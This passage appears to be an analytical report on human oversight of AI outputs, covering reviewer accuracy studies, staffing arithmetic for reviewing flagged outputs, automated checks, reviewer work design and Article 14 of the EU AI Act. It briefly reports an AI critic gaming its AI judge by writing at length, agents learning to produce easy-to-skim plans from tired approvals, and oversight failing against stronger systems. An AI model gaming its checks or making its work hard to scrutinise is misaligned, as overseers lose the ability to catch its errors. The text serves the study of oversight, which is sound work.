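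After about 16 hours of research each, participants answered roughly 74% of the questions correctly, no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% sure of an answer and would never find a contradiction in a right answer. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 94% if the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, but only to 79% if it would expose 20%. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell which kind of search they have done.

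Half the participants also saw research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts reviewed the research questions from cases where the AI was wrong, and thought that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, accuracy was highest when people didn't chat with the model at all, and each additional message was associated with lower odds of a right answer, which may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. People may also have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy but doesn't catch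 any of the model's errors on questions that people can't answer themselves, and such questions become more common as models take on harder work.

### Staffing for a million outputs a day

Suppose a company's AI produces a million outputs a day, with the same error rate and detector as in the running example. The outputs contain 20,000 errors, and the detector raises 116,000 flags, of which 98,000 are false. At the fact-checkers' overall pace of 25.2 checks an hour, reviewers need about 4,600 hours to check each day's flags, or 575 eight-hour shifts without a break. At the slower pace of 14.2 an hour, they need 1,021 shifts.

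The table compares several changes, using the faster pace. We assume the second automated check clears nine in ten false flags and mistakenly clears one in 20 real ones.

| Change | Flags to check | Hours | Shifts | Errors that no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116,000 | 4,600 | 575 | 2,000 |
| Halve the AI's error rate | 108,000 | 4,290 | 536 | 1,000 |
| Halve the time per check | 116,000 | 2,300 | 288 | 2,000 |
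| Add a second automated check of the flags | 26,900 | 1,070 | 133 | 2,900 |
| Flag only 1% of right outputs by raising the threshold | 21,700 | 860 | 107 | 8,100 |
| Check a random 1,000 flags | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 19,800 |

Halving the AI's error rate hardly reduces the work, because most flags are on correct outputs. The stricter threshold saves more than 80% of the work but leaves four times as many errors unseen. The second automated check saves almost as much work and misses only 900 more errors than the original system. Checking the remaining flags at 14.2 an hour would take 237 shifts, but they may be harder than average.

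Reviewers who checked 1,000 random flags could estimate the share that point to real errors to within about two percentage points, but they would correct only about 155 errors.

How a company sets up its model can matter more than any of these changes. Yorke found that the share of outputs flagged at a single threshold ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For a million outputs, the flagged ones would take 45 shifts to review at the low end and more than 2,000 at the high end.

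Task decomposition could also add to the workload. If the 116,000 flagged outputs produced questions for people at the same rate as the items in Xu and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would have about 205,000 questions to answer. Total review time would stay the same only if each question took little more than half as long as an ordinary check.

### Should automated checks replace item-by-item review?

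These figures support having automated checks review each item while people set the rules and audit the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls people in this role "over the loop". People "in the loop" approve each decision, and those "on the loop" step in when something looks wrong.

The case also rests on accuracy. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, a small model was 19 points more accurate than a majority vote. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they reject AI advice when it would help them most. Himmelreich thinks people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI.

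A design that needs less individual scrutiny might also preserve some human control. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can verify. The judge would have less to check and would not have to decide which system argued more persuasively.

The main objection is that automated checks can make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Yorke's eight configurations of GPT-4o agreed on the label for about three-quarters of the parliamentary questions. On 191 of these questions (21%), the shared label differed from the human coders' label. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but a second check by the same model would not have flagged any of these labels. A different model might help if it makes different errors.

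Training can create further weaknesses, because a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit it. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic quickly learned to win by writing at length, because the AI judge favoured longer text. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests of four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

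People still have limits when they audit outputs instead of reviewing them. Recchia and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes per question and still became more confident in wrong answers. An audit the next day is also too late to recall an email or restore a deleted file. The case for automated review is therefore strongest for frequent, reversible outputs whose errors are discovered later, such as database entries that can be checked against other records.

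### Should tools and jobs be rebuilt around reviewers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people oversee agents badly largely because developers and employers have not designed the work to suit them. They draw on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and becomes less prepared for the rare cases in which the machine fails.

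They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. The user pays even less attention, and the approvals become a worse guide to whether the plans were right.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments. An agent could ask the user for a first judgement, batch related changes, and ask what evidence would change the user's mind. They also want employers to have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, to prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

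One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep track of. They accept that better explanations and logs are part of the answer, but not all of it, because explanations can be wrong and people rarely examine them in detail. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. They reply that training on users' preferences can't be trusted to produce this alignment, because users prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less critical.

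There is still little evidence that the whole programme would work. Several of the proposals are new, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The coding-agent study is somewhat encouraging. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. The improvement could be due to the feedback, practice or both.

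Some of the measures also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each approval as a session goes on, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the metric. Friction also takes time, and if it doubled the length of a check, the 575 shifts would become 1,150. A company could afford that many shifts only if automated checks had already removed most of the flags, so better working conditions for reviewers and more automation may depend on each other.

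Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also take a broad view of oversight. They describe three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering the agent. A confidence score attached to the finished output can help only with auditing.

### Are people needed for values and shared errors?

Some decisions have no answer key for scoring an automated check. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions requires human input, particularly in unfamiliar situations. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) likewise expect overseers to detect violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions. An AI that has learned a discriminatory pattern may apply it with high confidence, and another AI trained on similar data may not detect the problem.

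People can also provide a check that fails differently from AI. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The results support using people as an additional check, even though both models were far more accurate than the human judges, about half of whom had started with a false belief.

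Even if oversight needs human values, people may not apply them well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions. People can also express many of their values in advance, as rules and worked examples, without judging each output.

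The practical difficulty is finding the outputs that need human judgement. If confidence scores are no better than chance at revealing errors about deception, reviewers can't find those cases by looking for low scores. They could sample outputs at random, but this would be slow. Suppose 100 of the million daily outputs are deceptive. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take about 50 hours at the pace of Xu and colleagues' raters, and there is less than a 10% chance that the sample would include even one deceptive output. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for other signals, such as patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate when it is confidently wrong.

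### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or disregard them, and stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance.

Knowing that an AI can make mistakes is a weak safeguard on its own. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, and a warning did not protect the clinicians in the chest radiography study. Yorke cites Green's related criticism that policies requiring human oversight often make assumptions about reviewers' abilities that still need evidence.

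Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that policy debates often confuse oversight with control, which makes it hard to design or evaluate systems that people are supposed to supervise. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that a person may remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine.

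Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on public-sector AI and found that they call for testing and oversight, but don't consistently call for organisations to report how outputs are routed to reviewers. The EU documents also leave important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds to providers. A regulator could ask for more direct evidence, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at their normal workload. A company that assigned 50 reviewers to the 116,000 daily flags could train them all to recognise automation bias, but they would still have only about 12 seconds for each flag.
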